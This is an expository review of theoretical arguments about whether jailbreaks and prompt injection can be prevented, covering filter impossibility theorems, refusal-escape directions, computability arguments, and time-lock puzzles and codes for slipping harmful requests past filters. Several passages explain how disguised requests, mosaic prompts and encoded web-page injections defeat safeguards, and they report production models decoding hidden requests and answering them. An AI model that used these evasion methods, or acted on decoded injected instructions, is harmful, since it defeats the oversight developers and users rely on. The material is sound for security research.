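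They conclude that prompts mostly call up skills from pretraining, and that successful jailbreaks indicate that alignment training masks unwanted skills instead of removing them. If so, a model that never learned a dangerous skill may be fairly safe from prompts that ask for it. An instruction priority isn't protected in this way, because revealing a PIN from the system prompt, for example, takes only copying, which a useful model has to be able to do.

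A prefix can still change what later layers attend to, because they take the altered output as input. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns substantially in real models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the theorem if the changes arise in later layers or in how much attention goes to the prefix itself. Petrov and colleagues also say that their results need not hold for prompts placed after the content. This matters more for system prompts, because the user's message comes after the developer's.

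However, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that, with suitable weights, prefixes on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function.

### A transformer that runs its prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim about typed prompts in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any function a computer can, using one prompt per function that works on every input. Computer scientists call such a system Turing-complete.

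The proof builds the transformer by hand. Its vocabulary has 23 tokens, most of them commands for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, such as move left, write 1, or jump to another command if the current cell is 0. The prompt is a program in this language. The transformer writes down each step it executes, works out the machine's current state from that record, and finally prints the result. The construction assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that looks only at the highest-scoring positions.

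The theorem states that one such transformer exists. It does not imply that a model trained on web text, or one trained to refuse, will run whatever program a user types. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with a given accuracy if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. They see no contradiction with the result of Qiu and colleagues, whose transformer is specially constructed.

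Qiu's machine is a good example of a secure ranking. The program comes first, and everything after it is data. If a developer's program computes replies that never reveal the PIN, whatever the data contains, the theorem guarantees that the transformer will follow that program on user inputs of any length. The same transformer would state the PIN under a different program, so it also meets the usefulness condition. A model can therefore compute any computable function and still give users no way to override the developer.

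This guarantee depends on how the user's text enters the machine. Users supply zeros and ones, and a fixed procedure outside the transformer encodes them using the same tokens that record the machine's steps. A user who could type those tokens directly could forge steps and put the machine into a state the developer's program would never reach.

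## Arguments from geometry and continuity

Reachability theorems concern whether any input, however strange, leads to a given output. Research on image classifiers began with the narrower question of how small a change to an ordinary input can cause a mistake. Some of the proofs in this research use only the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and several recent papers apply similar reasoning to language models.

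### Why most points lie near a border

On a globe, one hemisphere and all points within a tenth of a radius of it cover about 55 percent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, the corresponding region covers at least 99.6 percent. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Any other set covering half the sphere has at least as much of the surface within the same distance of it as the hemisphere does.

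In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used this to limit what any classifier can achieve. Suppose a classifier gives some class at most half of an n-dimensional sphere. It then either mislabels a random image of that class, or changes its label somewhere within distance ε of the image, with probability at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

V is the density of the class at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the sphere. With n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1 − 0.0042V. For an evenly spread class, V is 1 and nearly every image is vulnerable. If V is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

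Real images are far from evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. This adds thousands of dimensions but does not make the digits fundamentally easier to attack, because the density grows as fast as the exponential term shrinks. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

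Later work weakened the case further. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that concentration of measure could not fully explain the weakness of existing classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that, on a standard set of small photographs, the best possible classifier might fail on as few as 6.3 percent of images under a common limit on the attacker's changes. This estimate does not show that such a classifier can be trained. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data pack a lot of probability into small volumes, which is when V is large.

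### Jailbreaks as a matter of volume

Su, Kempe and Ullrich model their proof in *Mission Impossible* (2024) on that of Shafahi and colleagues. They split a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, the wording used to request it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept.

For a fixed concept, the model might give any of n complete replies. Its behavior after a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is a shape called a simplex. With three replies the simplex is a triangle, and each corner represents a model that always gives the same reply. If one of the three replies is harmful, and a prompt counts as a jailbreak when it raises the probability of that reply to at least p = 0.05, then the harmful zone covers about 90 percent of the triangle and the safe zone is a thin strip along one edge.

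An attacker who can move the model's output a distance ε on the simplex succeeds if this takes it into the harmful zone. Their Theorem 2 puts the probability that such an attacker can succeed at no less than

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n−1))), with a = (h − 1 − (n−1)p) / √((n−1)p(1−p)).

Here h is the number of harmful replies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used to estimate how much of the simplex lies in the harmful zone or within reach of it. The quantity γ is the highest density of trained models in the remaining safe volume, relative to an even spread. The probability is over training runs, not individual attempts, so if a developer repeated the training many times, the theorem would bound the share of the resulting models that the attacker could jailbreak.

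With 1,001 possible replies, 20 of them harmful, and p = 0.01, a is about 2.86, and the harmful zone fills 99.8 percent of the simplex before the attacker does anything. The zone is this large because a point picked uniformly at random from the simplex gives harmful replies about 2 percent of the probability on average, twice the threshold.

### Three premises of the volume argument

Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves harmful replies in the model's support and that few of the other replies in the support are irrelevant to the request. The first assumption is well supported, since Angell and colleagues obtained harmful replies from all five of their models by repetition. But it is hard to reconcile with the second, because the support includes every string of gibberish without truncation, and truncation may remove harmful replies along with the gibberish.

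The proof also requires counting the replies, and the count depends on how finely one divides them. If each of the 981 harmless replies in the example came in ten slightly different wordings, the harmful zone would shrink from 99.8 percent of the simplex to almost nothing, even if every model still refused as often. Su and colleagues argue that harmful replies vary so much in wording that no hand-written set of safe replies could match their number. But refusals can vary too, and the number of possible replies of each kind doesn't determine how often a model gives them.

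Another premise is that the attacker can move the output by ε toward harm. In the image theorems, ε limits the change to the image, which the attacker controls. Here it limits the change in the model's output, which depends on training. A model that ignores its prompt has an ε of zero. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, moving the output by ε can shift at most ε/2 of the probability to harmful replies. With p = 0.01, an attacker with ε = 0.02 can therefore jailbreak every possible model, and this result doesn't depend on the geometry of the simplex. Assuming a value for ε therefore assumes much of what a theory of jailbreaks should explain.

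The factor γ involves an even stronger assumption. Suppose training always succeeds, so that every trained model lands in the safe part of the simplex, out of the attacker's reach. In the example, that part has at most 0.2 percent of the volume, so the trained models must be at least 470 times as dense there as they would be if spread evenly. Whatever the numbers are, multiplying the density by the volume gives 1 or more, and the theorem's lower bound drops to zero or below. The bound is therefore informative only if safety training does not reliably concentrate models in the safe region, which is its purpose. Su and colleagues state this condition, but their theorem's heading, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", omits it.

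Their result on pretraining has a similar weakness. It limits how far a pretrained model's replies to harmful prompts can differ from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is the overall error divided by the share of harmful prompts in the training text. They cite an estimate, which they consider far too low, that 0.2 percent of Llama 2's training documents were harmful. At that share, the limit is 500 times the overall error, so it rules nothing out unless that error is below 0.002. With a billion parameters and ten billion distinct prompts, one term of the bound on that error is already about 0.2.

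The split into query and concept also fits instruction priority poorly. In the framework, the concept alone determines which replies are harmful, but whether stating a PIN violates the ranking depends on the system prompt. One could put the system prompt into the concept, which the attacker cannot change. The theorem would then need a separate ε for each system prompt, and for a model that ranked its sources well, ε would be small wherever the system prompt required secrecy.

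### A filter that cannot jump

Some applications place a filter in front of the model that rewrites suspicious prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a filter cannot have all of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- Every prompt is safe after rewriting.

Each prompt x has a score f(x) that measures how badly the model behaves and varies continuously with x. A prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The argument requires the space of prompts to be connected, meaning all in one piece, and to contain prompts on both sides of the threshold.

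Because the space is connected, some prompt z on the edge of the safe region is not safe itself but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so its score is exactly τ. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, and by continuity it must leave z unchanged too. After filtering, z therefore still has a score of τ, which is not below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in the language Lean, so any dispute concerns the premises.

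A one-dimensional example shows how small the guaranteed failure can be. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each prompt's score equal the number itself, and call a prompt safe if its score is below 0.5. The filter leaves every prompt up to 0.5 unchanged and sends each higher x to 1 − x, so 0.8 becomes 0.2 and 0.51 becomes 0.49. It is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and makes every other prompt safe except 0.5, which keeps its score of 0.5. If "safe" meant "at most 0.5", the filter would not fail on any prompt.

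Letting the filter change safe prompts slightly has the same effect. Consider a filter that leaves prompts up to 0.49 unchanged and replaces all higher ones with 0.49. Every rewritten prompt is safe, and the few safe prompts it alters change by less than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the result for filters that may change safe prompts' scores by up to ε, but it guarantees only that some rewritten prompt scores at least τ − ε, and that prompt may well be safe.

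In two or more dimensions the failure can be worse. Suppose the prompts form a disc, with the unsafe ones in the middle and the safe ones in a ring around them. A continuous filter that leaves the ring fixed cannot push the whole middle into it, just as a drumhead cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing, so some prompts stay strictly unsafe. The severity of the failure therefore depends on the shape of the safe region, which nobody knows for a real model.

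### When prompts stay strictly unsafe

Bhatt and colleagues also obtain strictly unsafe prompts by adding a condition on steepness. Let K be the largest factor by which the filter stretches distances, and let ℓ be the most it changes a prompt's score per unit of distance it moves the prompt. The filter leaves z in place, so it moves a prompt at distance d from z by at most (K + 1)d and lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. Any prompt whose score exceeds τ by more than ℓ(K + 1)d therefore remains unsafe after filtering.

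In the one-dimensional example, K and ℓ are both 1, so the filter can lower a score by up to 2d. A prompt at distance d is only d above the threshold, so no prompt meets the condition. More generally, ℓ depends on the filter, and any filter that brings every score down to τ or lower has an ℓ large enough that no prompt meets the condition. The theorem can therefore show that a particular filter is too weak, but not that every filter is.

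To test it, Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid whose axes measured how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and how much authority it invoked. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were above the threshold. They then computed what several filters would do on this grid. One smooth filter moved each cell almost along a line of constant score, so it barely tried to reduce the danger. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe under this filter, and they did, along with 65 others. A different filter could jump a limited number of steps across the grid:

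| Maximum jump, in grid steps | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |

The jumping filter is not continuous, so its success does not contradict results that assume continuity. It does suggest that requiring continuity significantly limits how well a filter can work.

### Prompts with nothing in between

There is little reason to make a real filter continuous. Prompts are discrete strings of tokens, so a filter can treat two prompts that differ by one word in completely different ways. Often it should, because a single word such as "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning.

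Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of observed scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space, and that the theorem applies to this function. That is true, but the point z may then not correspond to any string, in which case an attacker could not type it.

*The Defense Trilemma* also proves a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't assume continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites every unsafe prompt as a safe one, at least two prompts must share a rewrite. This is because the filter also leaves the safe rewrite of an unsafe prompt unchanged, so the unsafe prompt and its rewrite end up as the same text. A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with "Say that you can't help with this" satisfies the theorem and protects the model completely, as long as it can recognize unsafe prompts. It works by discarding information about what the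 user wrote. The paper's web page likewise describes a filter without continuity as equivalent to a blocklist.

Recognizing attacks is the hard part in practice, and existing defenses often err by blocking too much. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* finds that defenses against indirect prompt injection impair a model's handling of harmless text that resembles an instruction. These defenses do not meet the trilemma's requirement to leave safe prompts alone.

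Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude training-time alignment from their result, along with architectural changes, output filters and human review. Training falls outside the result because it changes the score function f, whereas a filter has to work with a given f. If training brings every score below the threshold, there is no unsafe region for the theorem to apply to. They report a borderline case, GPT-5 Mini, whose highest score on their grid was 0.50, exactly at the threshold, so no cell was strictly unsafe.

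If a trained model meets the usefulness condition for the PIN, its probability of stating the PIN must pass through one half as the system prompt changes continuously, in the space of input vectors, from one that allows the PIN to one that forbids it. But the developer writes the system prompt, and when that prompt is fixed and forbids the PIN, a continuous model can keep the probability close to zero for every user message.

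### Directions that lead away from refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, apply a continuity argument to the trained model itself. They picture a jailbreak as a path through the space of input vectors, from a harmful request the model refuses to a reworded one it answers. They track a signal in the model's final layer along this path. The signal rises as the model moves from refusing toward answering.

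A refusal-escape direction is a direction in which a small change to the input affects the signal without altering what the model takes the request to mean. Suppose an input has only two coordinates, (m, s), where m is harmful meaning and s is style, and the signal is 0.3s − 2m. The signal rises fastest in the direction (−2, 0.3). Removing the part that changes the meaning leaves the escape direction, (0, 0.3). An attacker who raises s by 10 raises the signal by 3 while asking for the same thing.

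To study this in real models, Chen, Liu and Cao collected 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination of five open models and five published attacks. They drew a straight line between the vectors of each pair. Many replies changed from refusals to answers within the first 5 percent of the line. Escape directions accounted for nearly all the local change in the signal at the points they examined.

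That last finding is less informative than it sounds. They represented harmful meaning by a single direction, the one to which the signal was most sensitive at the original request, so the escape direction there is zero by construction. They also added blank positions for the attacker's extra tokens. The meaning direction had only zeros at those positions, so any sensitivity there counted as escape. Using a single direction in a space of many thousands of dimensions also classes almost every other change as meaning-preserving. They suggest comparing successful jailbreaks with failed attacks and harmless edits, which would help separate a real effect from an artifact of these choices.

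### Exact and approximate elimination

Chen, Liu and Cao's impossibility theorem concerns removing escape directions completely. Parts of the network such as normalization tend to create these directions, so the attention layers and perceptrons must cancel them throughout some region of harmful inputs. The same layers must also produce the right behavior throughout a region of benign inputs. In the theorem, each requirement is a function that the layers must match exactly. If the two functions differ, no parameter setting can meet both requirements.

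The proof relies on the network's functions being real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. A polynomial that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere, and the same holds for every real-analytic function on a connected region. Once the layers match the required function on the harmful region, their behavior on the benign region is therefore also fixed. A model that always refuses can eliminate every escape direction but fails the theorem's benign requirement, which serves as a usefulness condition.

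The rigidity disappears as soon as small errors are acceptable. Suppose the layers must output 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and 1 for every x between 2 and 3. No real-analytic function can do this exactly. But

1 / (1 + e^(−40(x − 1.5)))

is real-analytic and comes within about two billionths of the target on both intervals. This is no special trick, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. Two continuous requirements on separate regions of this kind are therefore never incompatible if any error at all is allowed.

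Separating the two intervals still becomes harder as the gap between them narrows. If the gap shrank from 1 to 0.01, the curve would have to be about a hundred times steeper for the same accuracy. Harmful and harmless requests can be very similar, so a real network may need steep transitions that are hard to learn and easy for an attacker to exploit. The theorem does not quantify this difficulty. Chen, Liu and Cao acknowledge that suppressing escape directions below some threshold may be enough, and that they have not proved the two functions differ in every actual model.

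A rough calculation shows what such a threshold could be. Suppose the signal must rise by 5 to turn a refusal into an answer, and no escape direction in the region is stronger than r. A meaning-preserving path of length L can then raise the signal by at most rL. If an attacker adds 400 tokens, each represented by a vector of length 1, the straight path to the new prompt has length √400 = 20, so the model keeps refusing as long as r is below 0.25. For 40,000 added tokens, r would have to be below 0.025. Such a model would still have escape directions everywhere, but no meaning-preserving path of that length could turn a refusal into an answer.

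## Arguments from computability and cryptography

The geometric arguments need a measure of distance between prompts, and ordinary text has no obvious one. Arguments from the theory of computation don't need one, because they treat a defense as a program that examines text. Their proponents conclude that no such program can catch every bad prompt.

### A truth that no checker can prove

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version of this theorem about the lengths of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million random bits cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Chaitin showed that a proof system can almost never prove that a particular string is one of these.

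Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applied Chaitin's version to AI. Apostol Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He considers a policy that blocks some set of prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. His argument runs as follows:

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy also blocks.
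2. Fix a number n. For each blocked prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
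4. Writing n into this program takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever printed a prompt, a program of 10,020 bits would have output something that provably needs more than a million. The search therefore never ends, and the checker accepts no proof of T for any blocked prompt.

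The argument so far is Chaitin's theorem, and it is correct. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system, but this does not follow. The policy already blocks x. The checker cannot prove how long the shortest program for x is, but a filter can block x without that proof.

The same proof works for even numbers. Infinitely many of them have no program shorter than a million bits that outputs them, and the checker cannot prove this for any of them. Yet anyone can recognize an even number by its last digit. Similarly, the theorem applies to a filter that blocks every prompt containing "1234", because the set of blocked prompts is infinite, but no prompt containing "1234" gets through.

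To reach his conclusion, Vassilev would need to prove that some prompts that really are harmful lie outside the blocked set, but his proof never mentions the set of harmful prompts. Before the proof, he gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy. The proof then uses the statement about program length instead. A filter could also block a prompt even if no proof existed that the prompt was harmful.

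### The version for finite prompts

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. It has two cases. In the first, programs of at most n bits can output every blocked prompt, so T is false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts T. But according to the theorem, there is a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and a checker that rejects a false statement is working correctly.

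In the second case, some blocked prompt has no program of n bits or fewer, and Vassilev repeats the search argument for growing n. With finite prompts, n cannot grow without limit. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so if the longest prompt has 10 million bits, T is false for every prompt once n is slightly larger than that. For smaller n, the argument works only if the search program, including its checker, is shorter than n. A checker could avoid the contradiction by storing all the true statements of this kind in an enormous table. Nobody could compile that table in practice, but the theorem is meant to cover every checker.

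Vassilev also points out that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible attacks, and that no organization could test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. Both points are true, but a single rule can cover a huge number of prompts, and one can prove without testing any prompts that the filter for "1234" works.

Vassilev published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST (2026) announced it as a mathematical proof supporting a security model of continuous monitoring and updates. In the announcement, Vassilev says the goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, which is a form of budgeted robustness. This is sensible advice, but the long record of successful jailbreaks supports it better than the theorem does.

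Vassilev counts alignment training among the defenses his theorem covers, so he means the theorem to apply to a learned instruction priority. However, it also applies to a hand-written program that follows the instruction priority perfectly, so it cannot show that a learned instruction priority must fail.

### Judging what a program will do

A better argument would start from a property that no program can reliably detect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) finds one in the behavior of computer code. The paper defines "censorship" as any mechanism outside the model that restricts its inputs or outputs. A syntactic filter looks for patterns, such as banned words. A semantic filter judges meaning, including what any code the model writes would do.

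Arguments from computability use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the input-output behavior of programs. For any property of that behavior that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

No filtering algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will print a secret PIN. For any program A that prints nothing, we can build a new program that runs A and then prints the PIN. The new program prints the PIN exactly when A finishes. A filter that judged every such program correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given A finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

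Rice's theorem rules out a filter that never releases the PIN and never blocks a harmless program, but a filter can still avoid one of these mistakes. Suppose a filter runs each program in isolation for up to a thousand steps and releases the output only if the program has finished without printing the PIN. For programs that take no input, this filter never releases the PIN, but it blocks harmless programs that need more than a thousand steps.

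The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs, including ones that an adversary has written to be hard to analyze. But someone who needs a single program with a desired property can choose one that is easy to analyze, such as a program that only prints "hello" and so never prints the PIN. Even if no algorithm can decide for every possible AI system whether it respects its instruction ranking, a developer needs only one system that does. The transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed by hand can run a developer's program securely. A trained network is far harder to analyze than that construction, but undecidability does not imply that its ranking must fail.

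Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They add that verifying what programs do remains difficult in practice, as the history of malware detection shows.

### Codes and combinations

Their next theorem does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any one-to-one code the user specifies, and that the filter has access to the output but not to the code. A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

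Suppose a filter permits "It is sunny in Rome" and forbids "The PIN is 1234". If the user and the model both use a code that swaps these two sentences, the user learns the PIN from the remark about Rome, so the filter must forbid that remark too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so a filter that forbids any sentence must forbid them all.

This limits filters that see only the output, because the output doesn't show how the model chose it. But the theorem assumes that the model will reveal the PIN. The 2024 version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues), specifies that the code transforms the response the model would otherwise have given. If that response is a refusal, the user gets a coded refusal. The theorem thus shows that an output filter cannot reliably make up for a model that breaks its instruction ranking, but it does not show that the model must break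 it.

A model is safe against every code if its replies have the same probabilities whatever the PIN is, because the replies then contain no information about the PIN. A program that deletes the PIN from its input whenever the system message requires secrecy has this property.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains several permitted outputs in separate conversations and combines them into a forbidden one. Even if a filter permits only two outputs, the user can treat them as 0 and 1 and get the forbidden text one bit at a time. A four-digit PIN takes at most 14 outputs, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 PINs. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a completely secure output filter could permit only one output, which amounts to the model that always refuses.

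A model can prevent users from piecing together a secret across several conversations by following its instructions properly in each one. Telling a user whether the first digit of a PIN is above 4 already reveals part of the PIN, so a model that must keep the PIN secret should refuse that question too, and it can do so without knowing about the other conversations.

Harmful software, the main example Glukhov and colleagues give, is a harder case. A malicious program can consist of functions that are each harmless and useful. The model may respect its ranking in every conversation while the user still assembles something the developer wanted to prevent. Mosaic prompts are therefore a serious obstacle to preventing misuse, even for a model with perfect instruction priority. However, the user must know how the pieces fit together. For example, a model that prints single letters on request reveals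 little, because the user must already know a text to ask for its letters in order.

Glukhov and colleagues say a developer could completely verify a system that allows only preapproved inputs and outputs. It would work like a large lookup table, and checking every combination might take too much work. Their results do not cover filters that read the model's internal activations, but the researchers doubt such filters could give guarantees.

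### A message that takes time to unlock

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practical constraint that a filter must use much less computation than the model it protects, or it would add too much cost and delay. The paper shows that an attacker could exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can read, but only after a certain amount of computation.

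Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that opens only after a set time. Another analogy is a parcel containing a message inside a hundred nested boxes, each of which takes a minute to open. A guard who has one minute per parcel can't reach the message, but a recipient with more time can. Extra guards wouldn't help, because the boxes have to be opened in order. The parcel must also look like any other from the outside, or the guard could turn it away unopened.

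The mathematical version uses repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it repeatedly, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 77. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. They raise 2 to the power 1,024, and someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by replacing this exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes, only the puzzle's maker knows the factors and can use the shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, but nobody has proved it.

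The theorem starts with any language model M and any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts. If the squaring assumption holds, there is a modified model M′ and a way of disguising harmful requests such that:

- M′ responds to a disguised request almost exactly as M responds to the same request in plain text.
- M′ behaves exactly like M on nearly all innocent prompts.
- No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can distinguish disguised requests from innocent prompts with more than a small advantage. Here t is roughly the number of steps needed to unlock the puzzle, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

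A fast filter would therefore have to block innocent prompts about as often as disguised ones. This is a usefulness condition because it rules out a filter that blocks everything.

The theorem does not give the value of ε, which determines how much weaker the filter must be. Suppose unlocking takes 10¹² steps. If ε is 0.5, the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. If ε is 0.9, the limit rises to about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps, which is one-sixteenth of what the model needs. In the 2026 version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter, has about 12 billion parameters and that leading models are much larger. It is unclear whether that gap is large enough for the theorem to apply.

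The theorem also guarantees only that some model like M′ exists. Ball and colleagues built M′ to look for and solve hidden puzzles, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived. They argue that one counterexample is enough, because a regulator who cannot inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. This is correct for a universal filter, but a developer needs a filter for one particular model, and the theorem does not show that this is impossible. The *Quanta Magazine* headline that AI protections will always have holes therefore goes further than the proof.

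Further theorems cover stronger filters but need a stronger assumption, that the model and the attacker share a secret key, which effectively gives the model a backdoor. Under this assumption, no filter that runs in polynomial time can detect the disguised requests. The attacker can also defeat filters that rewrite prompts, by using a hidden mark that survives the rewriting. Unlike the result of Bhatt and colleagues, the result on rewriting filters does not require the filter to be continuous.

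For output filters, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a definition of harm. An output is harmful if it contains a locked message that someone could later open and use. No efficient filter can recognize these outputs, even if it runs for longer than the model. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two real filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34 percent through, and ShieldGemma let 79 percent through. When the prompts were written in simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66 and 88 percent, and ShieldGemma between 78 and 92 percent. Unlike time-lock puzzles, these codes take little computation to undo, so the filters may have failed because they had not learned to read coded text. A stricter filter could also have blocked the coded prompts just for looking unusual,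 which would not work against the theorem's disguised prompts.

### Judgment inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. In the 2026 version, they write more concretely that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. Their proof shows that much weaker filters can fail, but not that an equally powerful filter would succeed. They also ask how anyone would align a filter as capable as the model.

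The theorem is fairly good news for learned instruction priority. M′ responds to a disguised request almost exactly as M responds to the same request in plain text. If M refuses the plain request, M′ will unlock the disguised one and refuse it too. The attack works only because M already complies with some harmful requests, which Ball and colleagues assume. Their result limits what an outside filter can do for an unsafe model, but it gives no reason to think that a model cannot learn to refuse. By the time a model has unlocked a request, it has done the computation that the filter lacked the resources to do, and it can evaluate the request directly.

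Existing models have not always used this advantage. Ball and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which safeguards inside production models, including Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, missed hidden requests that the models then decoded and answered. Quanta Magazine attributes the same result to outside filters that could not decode the requests. Outsiders can't easily tell which part of a commercial product failed, but in either case the model decoded the request and still answered it. A model therefore has to judge its intermediate results as well as the original prompt.

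In a prompt injection attack, a web page can hide an encoded instruction. If the model decodes it, the decoded text appears among the model's own tokens, outside the input labeled as tool output. The instruction ranking then protects the user only if the model still treats that text as coming from the page.

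## Whether a model can tell whose instruction it is reading

Ranking instructions by source only helps if the model identifies the source correctly. If it mistakes a line on a web page for a request from its user, it can apply the ranking perfectly and still send the user's inbox to a stranger. The application supplies the role labels, but the model has to keep track of them as it reads. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that no ordinary language model can track them perfectly, and that preventing prompt injection completely therefore requires a change of architecture.

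### Same meaning, same decision

Pant and colleagues split the input into trusted text s, which the developer writes, and untrusted text u. Among the model's outputs they single out control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, where to route a request and whether to write to memory. Let C(s, u) be the probabilities of these decisions. A model has semantic-faithful control if, for every s and every pair of untrusted texts u and u′ with the same meaning,

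C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

The model may refuse a request because of what it asks for, but not because of how someone has spelled, translated or encoded it.

Semantic-faithful control differs from instruction priority. Suppose an email assistant forwards the inbox whenever any text asks it to, whatever the source or wording. It has semantic-faithful control because its decision depends only on meaning, yet every injection succeeds. An assistant that refuses a web page's request with probability 0.9999 in English and 0.99999 in French lacks the property, because the probabilities must match exactly, but an attacker limited to those two wordings would hardly ever succeed. A proof that semantic-faithful control is unattainable would therefore leave open whether a model can maintain a priority ranking among instructions.

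### How often a guess about the source must be wrong

The proof starts with a guessing problem. A fair coin decides whether to draw a trusted or an untrusted piece of text, and a guesser sees one vector that the model computed from it. How often the best guesser errs depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

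TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV).

Suppose a language has three words, "must", "the" and "thanks". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in trusted text, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in untrusted text. The distance is ½(0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the best guesser is wrong 25 percent of the time. It answers "trusted" for "must" and "untrusted" for "thanks", and tosses a coin for "the". On trusted text, it errs whenever the word is "thanks" (0.1) and on half the occurrences of "the" (0.15).

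An ordinary model gives each token the same starting vector, called its embedding, whatever the token's source. At this stage the word "the" in a system message is identical to "the" on a web page, so the error cannot be zero. Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that the two token distributions shared between 0.52 and 0.55 of their probability, depending on the tokenizer. This overlap equals 1 − TV, so the best guess from one token alone would be wrong 26 or 27 percent of the time.

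### From one word to a whole context

A model can use earlier context, as well as the token itself, to infer whose instruction it is reading. After the first attention layer, the vector for "the" can depend on all the text before it, including the role label. Pant and colleagues prove that the starting vectors overlap, but only assume that the later vectors, which determine what the model does, also overlap. They argue that a model with fully separate representations could not process user input in the same space as instructions.

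A model could distinguish trusted from untrusted text with zero error and still represent meaning in the same way for both. One coordinate of the vector representing the text could be +1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text, while the thousands of others represent meaning. No trusted vector would then equal an untrusted one, and the model would have only one fewer coordinate for representing meaning.

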